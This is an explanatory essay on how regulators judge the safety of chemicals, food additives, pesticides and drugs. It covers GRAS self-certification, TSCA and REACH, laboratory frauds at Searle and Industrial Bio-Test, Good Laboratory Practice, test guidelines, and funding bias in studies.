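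A company whose additive gave rats tumours could no longer argue that the dose was unrealistic, because the clause made no exception for small doses. The rule protected FDA's toxicologists from pressure but stopped them from using their judgement. FDA estimated that a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, would cause at most one cancer in 19 billion people. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency still could not approve it, because the law on colours contained a matching clause.

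The clause was also politically weaker than it looked. In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after rats that ate it developed bladder tumours. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months. Later research suggested that the tumours came from a process peculiar to rats, so the protesters were probably right about the risk, although nobody knew it then.

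Congress stopped applying the clause to pesticide residues in 1996 (Monosson, 2004, *Chemical Mixtures*). It still covers additives and colours. In January 2025 the FDA cited the clause when it withdrew permission for the food dye Red No. 3, which had caused tumours in male rats, even though the agency said the dye did not act this way in people.

### How a company declares its own ingredient safe

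Congress created the GRAS exemption so that companies would not have to apply for permission to use ingredients such as vinegar or flour. A company can conclude that an ingredient qualifies based on either scientific evidence or common use in food before 1958. Companies gradually extended the exemption to ingredients that few people had ever eaten.

Suppose a company wants to put a new plant fibre in cereal bars. It describes the fibre and the manufacturing process, estimates how much people will eat, and collects the safety studies. It often pays a panel of experts to review the file. If they conclude that the use is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), the company can start selling the bars. It may also notify the FDA, which replies that it has "no questions" if it sees no problem. If the FDA raises doubts, the company can withdraw the notice by asking the agency to stop evaluating it.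 Companies had withdrawn about 15 per cent of their notices by 2013, and some of the products stayed on sale afterwards.

FDA can still object later by treating the ingredient as an unsafe additive and the food as adulterated, as JD Supra's *The Changing Landscape of U.S. Food Additive Regulation* explains. But the agency has to find out about the ingredient first. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and investigators suspected an ingredient called tara flour. Two years later, FDA announced that tara flour was not generally recognized as safe (GRAS). With a new drug, the company would have had to settle the question of safety before selling it.

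The exemption also has a logical problem. An ingredient is supposed to qualify only if experts *generally* recognise its safety, which requires evidence they can read. Yet a company may decide in private that an ingredient qualifies, even if most experts have never heard of it.

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made these judgements in the 451 notices that companies sent FDA between 1997 and 2012. Employees of the manufacturer made 22.4 per cent of the judgements, and employees of a consulting firm it had hired made 13.3 per cent. Expert panels made the other 64.3 per cent, but the manufacturer or its consultant had picked every panel.

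Ten people filled 433 of the 1,004 seats on the 290 panels, although 216 people served on at least one panel. One person sat on 128 panels. All ten called themselves consultants, and five also listed academic positions.

The study doesn't show that any of these ingredients was unsafe, or that anyone changed a verdict to please a client. Companies may have kept choosing the same people because they knew the subject and FDA trusted their work. Three of the six authors worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which wanted tighter oversight, but anyone can repeat the counts from public documents. The larger problem is that the study could only cover companies that had notified FDA. Neltner and some of his colleagues had earlier estimated that manufacturers had cleared about 1,000 other substances without telling the agency. They found only one case during the same fifteen years in which FDA asked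 companies for a determination it had not received. In 2010, when young people were being injured or dying after drinking alcohol with added caffeine, FDA wrote to four companies, none of which had made a determination.

The flavouring industry's trade association sponsors a standing panel to judge flavourings. Bernard Oser, who ran the New York testing laboratory, told FDA's interviewers that he organised the panel and headed it for about thirty years, and that Arnold Lehman regarded its members as beyond challenge. By 2013 it had judged more than 2,700 flavourings. FDA monitored its decisions but did not review them. A standing panel depends less on any single manufacturer than a panel assembled for a particular product, but it still depends on the industry. This panel also published its decisions without the supporting safety data.

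### The GRAS reforms

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told FDA to explore ending secret GRAS conclusions, and the agency proposed its rule in August 2026. *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what would change. A company would have to send FDA a notice explaining why it considers an ingredient GRAS and listing the supporting studies, but would not have to supply the underlying data. It could sell the ingredient before sending the notice and while FDA was considering it. For an ingredient already on the market, the company could give only the ingredient's name, its uses and proof of earlier sale.

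The rule would also create no new penalties, but FDA would consider a missing notice when deciding which ingredients to investigate. The agency cannot finish the rule before 2027, and companies would then have about twenty months to comply, so the first compulsory full notices would arrive in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, acknowledged that compulsory approval would need an act of Congress, and officials repeated at a webinar in October that the GRAS exemption would stay (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The agency has asked Congress for the power to require approval, and Senate Democrats have a bill that would make it review every GRAS substance. Even the duty to notify may be challenged in court, because earlier administrations held that FDA could not impose one by regulation.

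### Sixty-two thousand chemicals

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, companies were already making or importing about 62,000 industrial chemicals. The Act let them continue without supplying any safety data. To order tests on one of these chemicals, EPA generally had to issue a formal regulation, after finding either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial. EPA therefore often needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could require the tests that would show whether it was. By 2005, EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000, according to the Government Accountability Office.

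Makers of new chemicals had to notify EPA ninety days before starting production. If the agency did not act in that time, the makers could go ahead, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law. Only about 15 per cent of the notices contained any health or safety test data. Companies also had a reason not to look for problems, because the Act required them to tell EPA about any substantial risk they learned of but did not generally require the tests that might reveal one.

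EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard it was to prove a case even against a substance widely known to be dangerous. The agency spent ten years on the evidence and in 1989 announced that it would phase out almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but the Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling the risk, and the judges said that EPA had not properly compared a ban with milder measures. They also objected that, on EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipes, shingles and coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives.

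The judges had a reasonable point about those three products. But to meet their standard, EPA would have had to estimate the costs and benefits of one alternative after another, for each use of each chemical. EPA banned no other existing chemical under that power in the next 25 years.

The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA now has to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical is too risky, and considers it only when choosing what to do about the chemical. It can require tests by issuing an order, which is quicker than writing a regulation. It must also keep at least twenty evaluations of existing chemicals going at a time. By the end of 2024 it had issued final rules on five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated, including a ban on the only type of asbestos that Americans still imported. But for chemicals already on sale, EPA still has to show the risk.

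In 2026 the dispute has been about money as well as powers. Companies' fees pay for roughly a quarter of EPA's new-chemicals programme, and the agency's authority to collect them was due to expire at the end of September (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*, 2026). A stopgap law extended it (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The need to renew the fees gave Congress an occasion to reopen the rest of the Act. The House and Senate both produced drafts, and in August more than thirty scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). After the November elections, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the rest of the Act alone (*The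 "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

### No data, no market

EPA has much stronger powers over pesticides. Monosson explains that the 1947 pesticide law mainly protected farmers from products that didn't work, and that the present system dates from amendments passed in 1972. EPA requires studies before it registers a pesticide. It can also demand new studies of a pesticide already on sale, and suspend the registration if the company doesn't provide them.

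In 1988 Congress told EPA to re-examine the older pesticides and made the manufacturers pay for any missing tests. The agency sorted the pesticides into about 600 groups of related ingredients, and manufacturers dropped more than a third of them. Some of these products were probably dangerous, while others may have been harmless but sold too little to justify the cost of the studies.

The European Union took a similar approach to industrial chemicals in 2007, with a law called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Its motto is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards. Companies must supply more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Chemicals already on the market had to comply too, in stages that ended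 in 2018. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

The agency can register a chemical without judging it safe. It first checks that the file is complete, and until 2016 it left this to software, which could detect whether a company had entered something under each heading but not whether the entry made sense. Companies can also replace a test with an argument, for example that a similar chemical has already proved harmless. German government scientists examined the files on nearly 2,000 of the chemicals sold in the largest amounts and reported in 2015 that more than half failed at least one of the requirements they checked. The European agency's own detailed checks have also found gaps in most of the files it examined, though these results exaggerate the problem because the agency concentrates on files it has reason to doubt.

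The chemicals in these faulty files generally stayed on sale while the agency asked for more information, so in practice permission to sell depended more on submitting a file than on the quality of its data. The law originally required detailed checks of only 5 per cent of files, and the Commission raised this to 20 per cent in 2020. Even so, European officials start with far more evidence than EPA had in 1976, and a company that leaves out a study is breaking the law.

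### Disasters, doctors, patents and numbers

Visible disasters are the most familiar explanation for these differences, but they don't fully explain them, because a disaster can lead legislators to act without moving the burden of proof. Monosson quotes a "working hypothesis" that toxicology grows in response to laws, which respond to real or perceived tragedies. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within days, and thalidomide caused injuries that parents could easily see. The harm from a solvent that slightly raises the rate of cancer thirty years later is not visible in this way. But some chemical scandals were well known too. By 1976 many Americans knew that PCBs, oily liquids used in electrical equipment, had spread into rivers and fish. Congress banned PCBs by name in the Toxic Substances Control Act, but still left EPA to prove its case against almost every other chemical.

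Doctors also helped evaluators gain power over drugs. They choose medicines for other people and have good reasons to want an outsider's opinion, which is why the American Medical Association had tried to provide one. The buyers of industrial chemicals are mostly other manufacturers, who care about price and performance, and the people who breathe the fumes are often not customers at all. Evaluators may need allies of some kind, but these do not have to be doctors. No similar profession supported the regulation of pesticides, and fruit growers had even persuaded Congress to stop FDA's research on lead, yet EPA gained strong powers over pesticides after a decade of campaigning by environmentalists.

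Patents explain more of the difference, because they determine who will pay for studies. A company with a patent on a drug or a pesticide can expect years of sales without direct competition, so it can afford expensive studies. If twenty companies make the same solvent, none of them wants to pay for a study that helps the other nineteen. To address this, REACH requires companies that register the same chemical to share animal data and divide the cost. Drug companies also have a reason to meet FDA's standards because they keep coming back with new products, while the maker of an old solvent may never need anything from EPA.

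Evaluators also faced many more chemicals than drugs already on sale. FDA settled about 3,300 cases in eighteen years when it re-examined old drugs, or roughly 180 a year. At that rate EPA would have needed more than three centuries for its 62,000 chemicals. The comparison is rough, since many of the drugs shared ingredients and many of the chemicals hardly needed a full review. Legislators can still demand data on thousands of old chemicals, as they did with REACH, by starting with those sold in the largest quantities, but officials cannot read most of the files closely.

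Pesticides are the most useful test of these explanations, because the same agency regulates them with the same science as industrial chemicals. They had no disaster like thalidomide and no medical profession, but they had patents and only about a thousand active ingredients. This suggests that money and the number of substances did more than disasters or doctors to determine how much power evaluators got, while disasters often determined when they got it. One comparison cannot settle the matter, particularly since legislators may have been readier to distrust pesticides because they are poisons that farmers spray on food.

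### What strong powers cost

Approval takes time, and some useful products never reach the market. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about forty new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 drug law and about sixteen a year afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. Many of the missing drugs might also have had little value, since nearly a third of the older products failed when outside experts re-examined them.

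Delays in approval harmed some patients. British doctors were using propranolol, one of the first beta blockers, in the mid-1960s, but FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1976. Such delays are easier to defend for drugs than for a new glue or dye, because a patient who takes a useless medicine may miss an effective one. A full set of animal studies can also cost more than a minor chemical will ever earn, so requiring them for every substance would favour the largest companies.

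Treating old and new industrial chemicals differently creates another problem. If EPA takes a year to review a safer solvent, factories will keep using the old one, which may never have been reviewed. Manufacturers are right to complain about this. Congress could reduce the old solvent's advantage by making the new one easier to sell, or by requiring data on both. The Senate's 2026 draft focuses on reviewing new chemicals. For pesticides, Congress chose in 1988 to bring old products up to the standard for new ones.

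## If companies run their own tests, why should anyone believe the results?

In the early 1970s, American officials usually judged a company's animal studies from its written report. According to *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), the FDA trusted manufacturers to supply reliable data on additives until 1975. That year the agency sent a task force to examine the original records of the drug company G. D. Searle.

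### Searle and Industrial Bio-Test

FDA investigators had noticed problems in the animal studies of two Searle medicines already on sale, Aldactone for high blood pressure and Flagyl for infections. The task force examined 25 animal studies of seven products, including 11 studies of the sweetener aspartame.

FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, described the findings at a Senate hearing in January 1976, reported in The Cancer Letter's *"Sloppy" Searle Studies Described by FDA at Kennedy Hearing*. Searle had not passed on a contractor's report that liver and testicular tumours became more common as the dose of Aldactone rose. Staff had cut lumps out of three live animals and left the animals in the study. Two of the lumps were malignant, and Searle did not report them. When two of its pathologists disagreed about the Flagyl slides, Searle sent FDA only the second, much more favourable report.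 Searle then wrote a new report to correct its mistakes on Aldactone, but that report also contained many mistakes.

Daniel Searle, the chief executive, told the senators that the faults were essentially "systems problems". This was partly true, since the task force also traced many of them to a lack of quality control. A grand jury investigated the company but did not indict it. Senator Gaylord Nelson wanted to take testing away from manufacturers and give it to a federal agency or other third parties, but Congress left testing with the companies.

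FDA still had to decide whether it could trust the aspartame studies. University pathologists re-examined twelve of them under a contract that Searle paid for but could not control, and FDA's own staff examined three more. The pathologists found few discrepancies, if any, that would significantly affect the results. FDA's team found a photograph of rat feed in which particles of the test substance were visibly uneven, so the rats could have eaten around them. It also found records that seemed to show one man examining 329 fetuses in two days, although he estimated that he did about thirty a day. Nobody could find out afterwards what the rats had eaten, but FDA decided that none of these problems would change the conclusions, and aspartame went on sale in 1981.

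Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was much worse. It was the largest private toxicology laboratory in the country and carried out about 22,000 studies in a quarter of a century. In 1976 FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of them. Schneider's *Faking It*, an article that an environmental group published shortly before the trial, describes what investigators learned, based on grand jury testimony. In a room that staff called the "Swamp", a faulty watering system soaked the cages, and about 80 per cent of the animals in one two-year study died. Their bodies decomposed so fast that they oozed through the cage floors. Loose rats and mice bred in the building and chewed the toes of the caged animals.

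These conditions could make a product look safer than it was. A pathologist can't find tumours in a body that has rotted away. One technician said that IBT also ordered a thousand new mice to replace those that had died in tests for the pesticide maker Chemagro, and did not record the change. A mouse that joins a study halfway through gets half the exposure, so it has less chance of developing a tumour.

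Chemagro's plan included a group of mice fed a known carcinogen, to show that this kind of mouse could get cancer. Too few of those mice survived. The technician, Philip Smith, testified that a manager told him to substitute results from another client's study, in which staff had painted the carcinogen on the animals' skin, and to convert the amount into an equivalent dose in food. IBT also ended the tests after fourteen months, although the plan required eighteen.

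A federal grand jury indicted IBT's president, Joseph Calandra, and three colleagues in 1981 over studies of four products. On 21 October 1983 a Chicago court convicted the three colleagues of mail fraud, and The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* adds that the court convicted two of them of making false statements to the government. Calandra's case had ended in a mistrial because of his health. One of the three, Paul Wright, had come to IBT from the chemical company Monsanto, supervised the study of a Monsanto soap ingredient, and then returned to Monsanto as manager of toxicology.

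It took years to work out which products were affected. More than 200 pesticides had reached the market with the help of IBT data. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that by July 1983 EPA had found 801 IBT tests on 140 chemicals to be invalid. A false study leaves open whether a product is safe. After the trial, the newspaper reported that other laboratories had since proved the four products safe. One of them, the painkiller naproxen, is still widely used. FDA banned another, Wright's soap ingredient triclocarban, from consumer soaps in 2016 because manufacturers had not shown that it was safe for long-term daily use or worked better than plain soap and water.

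Public money would not have prevented the fraud. The Pentagon paid IBT more than $8 million to study irradiated beef, and in 1974 the FDA paid IBT about $400,000 for four tests. Neither agency had a reason to want a false result, but both trusted IBT's reports as much as everyone else did.

### How Good Laboratory Practice works

FDA proposed its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in 1976 and brought them into force in June 1979. EPA (1983) announced its own version eleven days after the IBT verdict. The rules cover studies in animals, cells and the environment, but not trials in patients.

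A laboratory that plans to feed a new weedkiller to rats for two years must first write a protocol that states the doses, the number of rats, the length of the study and the measurements. The staff must record any later change and the reason for it. An inspector can then see from the dates if the study stopped four months early.

The laboratory must also name a study director, who is responsible for the whole study and signs the final report. At IBT, Smith wrote reports using a table of deaths that Wright had given him. When Canadian officials asked for the underlying records, Smith spent months making up numbers to fit the table. With a named director, investigators know whom to question or prosecute.

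A quality assurance unit, whose members don't work on the study, inspects the study while it is under way and compares the report with the original records. At Searle, somebody changed a pathologist's chart of tumours after the pathologist left the company. A quality assurance unit should catch this kind of change when it compares the chart with the pathologist's notes.

The laboratory has to archive its raw data, tissue samples and slides, which in Germany it must keep for fifteen years. Another pathologist can then examine the same slides, as the university team did with aspartame. Archiving also makes fraud harder, because a forger has to invent consistent weights, feed records and dates instead of a single table.

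Finally, government inspectors visit the laboratory, check that the quality unit is doing its job, and trace some finished studies back from the report to the first handwritten entry. If they find violations serious enough to undermine the studies, and milder penalties would not work, FDA can disqualify the laboratory and refuse to rely on its work.

| Part of GLP | What it helps to catch | What it can miss |
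|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | Studies cut short, measurements dropped | A badly designed study |
| Study director | Reports that nobody answers for | A dishonest director |
| Quality unit | Differences between the records and the report | Records that were false from the start |
| Archive | Missing data, disputed diagnoses | Tissue that decayed before anyone collected it |
| Inspection | Invented records, a lazy quality unit | Laboratories that nobody visits |
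| Disqualification | Known offenders | Offenders nobody has discovered |

The quality unit works for the same company as the people it checks, so the system depends heavily on government inspectors. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014) found that EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year out of about 1,400 that produced pesticide studies. At that rate, the average laboratory would wait roughly 17 to 27 years between visits. EPA chose laboratories partly by how many studies they submitted, so the busiest could expect earlier visits. But most inspections took place after EPA had approved the pesticide, and the agency had halved the programme's budget and staff in five years. FDA ran a separate programme, and in some years both agencies inspected the same laboratory because neither knew of the other's plans.

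Germany does better, inspecting each of about 146 facilities roughly every three years, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany* (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026). Schmidtsdorff and Strüh work for the federal GLP office, but the inspection dates support the frequency they report. American laboratories also wanted more inspections, since some had trouble selling their studies abroad without an inspection.

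GLP has not stopped fraud completely. In 1994 Craven Laboratories, its owner and fourteen employees were sentenced for falsifying pesticide tests, although the laboratory had been working under EPA's rules. But there has been no known American case since on the scale of IBT, which lost or invented data for a large part of the country's testing without any inspector noticing.

### Careful records of the wrong test

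GLP does not require a good experiment. Le Vitt (1992), in *Beyond Good Laboratory Practice*, admired the rules but noted that under them "it is possible to conduct precisely a set of useless tests". For example, a laboratory can record every rat's weight correctly and still use a kind of rat that the chemical doesn't harm.

A laboratory can keep good records and still get a wrong result if its test isn't sensitive enough. Japan came across this problem with AF-2, a preservative that manufacturers put in tofu. Bruce Ames's bacterial test at first gave a negative result for AF-2, as Sofuni (2017) recalls in *Evolution of genotoxicity test methods in Japan*. Ames's group then made more sensitive strains of the bacteria, which reacted strongly. AF-2 also caused cancer in mice, and Japan banned it in 1974.

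Experimenters can guard against this with a positive control, a group that receives something known to cause the effect. If that group shows nothing, the experiment could not have detected harm from the test chemical either. IBT's missing group of cancerous mice would have been a positive control. Environmental Health News' *Industry studies show evidence of bias and misleading conclusions* describes a later review by scientists of a manufacturer's studies of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. The laboratory had found no effect on the behaviour of young rats exposed to high levels of lead, which is known to damage the developing brain, so its failure to find an effect of chlorpyrifos was weak evidence that it had none.

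The argument over GLP reached its height in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that acts weakly like the hormone oestrogen. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected that FDA and the European Food Safety Authority had relied mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses. The agencies had given much less weight to hundreds of publicly funded studies, many of which found harm. Myers and his 35 co-authors argued that academic work faces tougher checks than GLP imposes, because scientists have to compete for grants, satisfy a journal's reviewers, and see whether other laboratories can repeat their results.

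They also criticised particular GLP studies. In two earlier studies, even a powerful artificial oestrogen had no effect, so the positive control had failed. In a newer study, directed by Rochelle Tyl of the research institute RTI, the mice responded only to very high doses of natural oestrogen.

Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, replied that her critics had ignored the difference between exploratory research and studies that follow an official guideline. Exploratory researchers look for new effects with new methods. Regulators need measurements that other scientists have checked, and Tyl described how new measurements get into the guidelines. Vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, answered that her reply only gave more evidence that her study was flawed.

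Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), five scientists from trade associations for chemicals, pesticides, oil, soap and groceries, defended GLP more generally in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*. They pointed out that a regulator can get all the records of a GLP study and redo the analysis, while a journal's reviewers normally see only a summary. They agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion for using a study, but thought GLP studies deserved more weight.

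In their reply, *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), Myers and his colleagues accepted that the rules made fraud less likely. They added that the prostates of the untreated male mice in Tyl's study averaged more than 72 milligrams, compared with 46 in an earlier study at the same institute. They also said Tyl had given three different ages for the mice: about fourteen weeks in the published article, and five or six months at later hearings. GLP is meant for checking a report against its records, but it applies to the report that a laboratory sends to the agency, and the mistake may have been only in the journal article.

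The last exchange came in May 2010. Tweedale, a consultant who specialises in rebutting industry science, wrote in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2010) that companies and regulators had used GLP to shut out almost all good academic studies of existing chemicals. He based this on reading almost 30,000 papers, most of them in part, and gave no count that others could check. Becker, Janus and colleagues replied in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010) that they had never proposed to exclude academic work. They agreed that researchers should disclose funding and share data, and that companies should publish more.

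By then both sides accepted that GLP makes records more reliable but can't by itself make a study valid. Myers was right that a regulator who wants to know whether bisphenol A is harmful at low doses should first ask whether the experiment could have detected the harm, and that a failed positive control is a good reason to reject a study, even one with perfect paperwork. Becker was right that a regulator often can't check an academic result, and academics can also be careless or report only their best findings. An agency can address both problems by requiring positive controls in industry's studies and asking academics for their raw data, without treating GLP as a measure of scientific quality. European pesticide law has moved some way towards this. Since 2011 a company applying for approval has had to search the previous ten years of scientific literature and include what it finds.

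In practice, though, regulators gave the academic studies little weight. According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, the FDA and its European counterpart had promised to consider all the data on bisphenol A, but left out nearly 1,000 studies because they did not meet GLP standards.

Becker's second letter also relied on more than GLP, stressing that companies follow official test guidelines, which specify the animals, the doses and the effects to measure. If those guidelines determine what a study can detect, who writes them matters a great deal.

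### Who writes the guidelines?

For pesticides and industrial chemicals, many of the test methods come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. A government usually proposes a new guideline. Experts draft it, and several laboratories try the method on the same chemicals, often without knowing which is which, to see whether they get the same results. Companies, environmental groups and animal welfare groups can join the discussions, but the member governments must agree on the final text.

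In 1981 the OECD's members also agreed on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one country follows the OECD's guidelines and GLP, other members must accept the study, though they don't have to reach the same conclusion about the product. By 2025 the system covered 45 countries. Schmidtsdorff and Strüh write that it can save multinational companies about 70 per cent of their animal experiments and costs. For that to be true, the average study would otherwise have to be done a little more than three times. This is plausible for a pesticide sold around the world, but less so for a chemical sold in one or two countries.

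Mutual acceptance also gives companies a strong reason to use the official method even when scientists have a better one. A study that follows the guideline is valid in 45 countries, while regulators may dispute one that doesn't. Because all the members must agree to change a guideline, it can stay in use long after specialists have found its weaknesses. Bernard Oser, the New York laboratory owner who opposed publishing FDA's methods in the 1950s, had feared something like this.

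Japan's tests for genetic damage from drugs show how experts choose a method. After the AF-2 affair, Japanese scientists tried more than ten different tests, using bacteria, yeast, fruit flies, silkworms, mice and cultured cells. By 1979 a government research group had narrowed these to five it considered feasible. In 1980 a revised law required genetic tests for new drugs but did not explain how to do them, and companies in Japan and abroad asked for instructions. The health ministry set up an expert group in 1982, published a draft guideline in 1983, revised it after comments from Japan and other countries, and issued the final version in 1984.

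The final guideline had three tests, which look for mutations in bacteria, broken chromosomes in cultured mammalian cells, and chromosome damage in live rodents. The tests complement one another, because a chemical may break chromosomes without causing small mutations, and an animal's body may destroy a chemical that damages cells in a dish. But the experts also had to consider what ordinary laboratories could do. For example, they dropped the specific-locus test, which looks for mutations inherited by the offspring of exposed mice, because it takes an enormous number of animals. Feasibility is a sensible criterion, but it means a standard set of tests can miss some known kinds of harm as well as unknown ones.

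### Did harmonisation lower standards?

In 1990, the drug regulators of Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), now the International Council for Harmonisation, together with the drug industry's associations from the same three places. Companies therefore had half the seats in the group that decided which tests they would have to do.

ICH aimed to spare companies from repeating studies for the three authorities, which wanted slightly different versions. The repetition wasted money, delayed medicines and killed animals for no scientific benefit. In 1997 ICH recommended a standard set of genetic tests much like Japan's.

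The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in *Social Studies of Science* in 2002 that ICH had lowered safety standards in toxicology while presenting this as scientific progress. They had good examples. For drugs that people would take for years, American and Japanese regulators had often wanted year-long rat studies, but ICH settled on six months. For dogs and other non-rodents, it chose nine months, although regulators knew of some drugs whose harmful effects had appeared only in longer studies. It also let companies replace one of the two long cancer studies, usually the one in mice, with a shorter test.

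Defenders argue that most of these changes lost little information. Companies still had to run two-year cancer studies in rats for most long-term drugs, and these could reveal serious damage that appeared after the sixth month. Mouse tumours had often proved irrelevant to people. ICH has also added requirements. In 2005 it called for a special trial of most new drugs to check whether they disturb the heart's rhythm, because several medicines had caused sudden deaths this way.

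Abraham and Reed were right that ICH reduced several requirements, and that the companies helped make decisions that benefited them. They did not show that more patients came to harm as a result, which would be very hard to show because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons and each withdrawal has many possible causes. ICH's defenders couldn't easily prove their case either. Much of the evidence that longer studies added little was in companies' confidential files, so outside toxicologists had to take it largely on trust.

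ICH later found a better way to settle such a question. Companies had proposed skipping the two-year rat study when other evidence already made its result clear. From 2013 ICH asked them to predict each study's result in writing before the study finished, and regulators made their own predictions from the same information. Neither side could change its predictions before comparing them with the results. In 2022 ICH allowed companies to make a case for leaving out the rat study for some drugs. Since 2015, only regulators have formally adopted ICH guidelines, though industry associations still help to draft them.

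### Replacing the animals

Regulators now have to decide whether to trust tests that use no animals. In December 2022 Congress made clear that companies may use evidence other than animal tests to get a drug into human trials. In April 2025 FDA announced that it wanted animal studies to become the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to attach to one target. Monkeys often react to these human proteins as foreign, which limits what a long study can reveal. In December 2025 FDA proposed shortening or dropping six-month monkey studies for many of these antibodies. Britain had published its own plan that November, including a new national centre for validating alternatives. In 2026 Schmidtsdorff and Strüh listed the spread of non-animal methods among the reasons countries need to keep harmonising how they apply GLP.

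Validating a method means showing that different laboratories get the same result and that the result predicts what regulators care about. The European Union has had a centre for this since 1991, and the United States has a committee of federal agencies that Congress made permanent in 2000. Their hardest problem is choosing what to compare a new method with, because if it disagrees with a rat study, either one could be wrong.

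Allergic skin reactions were a good place to start, because scientists already had data from people. In 2021 the OECD adopted its first guideline for combining several non-animal tests into one decision. In one version, the laboratory tests whether a chemical binds to proteins, triggers a warning response in skin cells, and activates immune cells, then accepts the result on which at least two of the three tests agree. If each test were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). In practice the errors overlap, since a chemical that won't dissolve can interfere with all three tests. The combination still predicted human reactions at least as well as the mouse test it could replace.

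Procter & Gamble developed the first of these tests, the fragrance maker Givaudan the second, and the cosmetics companies Kao and Shiseido the third. The companies wanted the tests to work, partly because Europe was banning cosmetics tested on animals. But the European centre's scientists reviewed the methods, laboratories outside the companies repeated them, and governments had to agree to the guideline. Anyone can read the results and the list of chemicals.

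A method that a company uses for one drug is harder to check. In 2022 scientists mostly from Emulate, which sells a "liver chip" (a small device containing living human liver cells), reported that the chip had identified 87 per cent of the drugs in their test that were toxic to people's livers, with no false alarms. This was impressive, but they had tested only 27 drugs, and Emulate had run the study itself. FDA has accepted the chip into a programme that assesses new methods for a stated purpose. It can also accept evidence from an unvalidated method in a single application. That lets scientists try better tests without waiting years for 45 countries to agree, but the company's data usually remain confidential, so toxicologists outside FDA may not be able to tell how well the method worked.

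## Who pays for evaluation, and does it change the findings?

A company that pays for a study may control a great deal or very little of it, depending on how the money reaches the scientists. Most companies hire testers directly. Drug companies also pay compulsory user fees, which help fund the FDA's reviews. Governments fund a few laboratories of their own, and carmakers and the US government jointly fund an institute that neither runs.

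| Way of paying | Example | What the payer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the tester | Most drug trials and pesticide studies; the Kettering Laboratory | Choice of tester, much of the design, whether anyone does a second study |
| Developers pay the agency | FDA's drug review | Deadlines and working methods, through negotiations every five years |
| State pays for its own laboratory | National Toxicology Program | The laboratory's budget and priorities |
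| Industry and state pay into a separate body | Health Effects Institute | Broad research topics, and the size of the next contribution |

### When the developer hires the tester

The best evidence on hired testers comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, gathered 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked, with a plausible range of 17 to 37 per cent. If 50 in 100 other studies reported that a product worked, we would expect about 64 in 100 company-funded ones to do so. Company-funded studies were also 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Only four papers compared results on harm, and their findings were too inconsistent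 to settle whether funding made a difference.

Badly run trials don't seem to explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups of studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Companies' studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, but their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results.

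Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, as Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reported. That is too strong, because there are at least two other explanations to rule out. Companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, so their trials might succeed more often even if every trial were run fairly. Companies may also leave failed trials unpublished. In Erick Turner's study of antidepressants, the FDA judged about half of all the trials positive, but these made up 73 per cent of the trials published in journals. That difference is larger than the average gap in the Cochrane review, although publicly funded researchers also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

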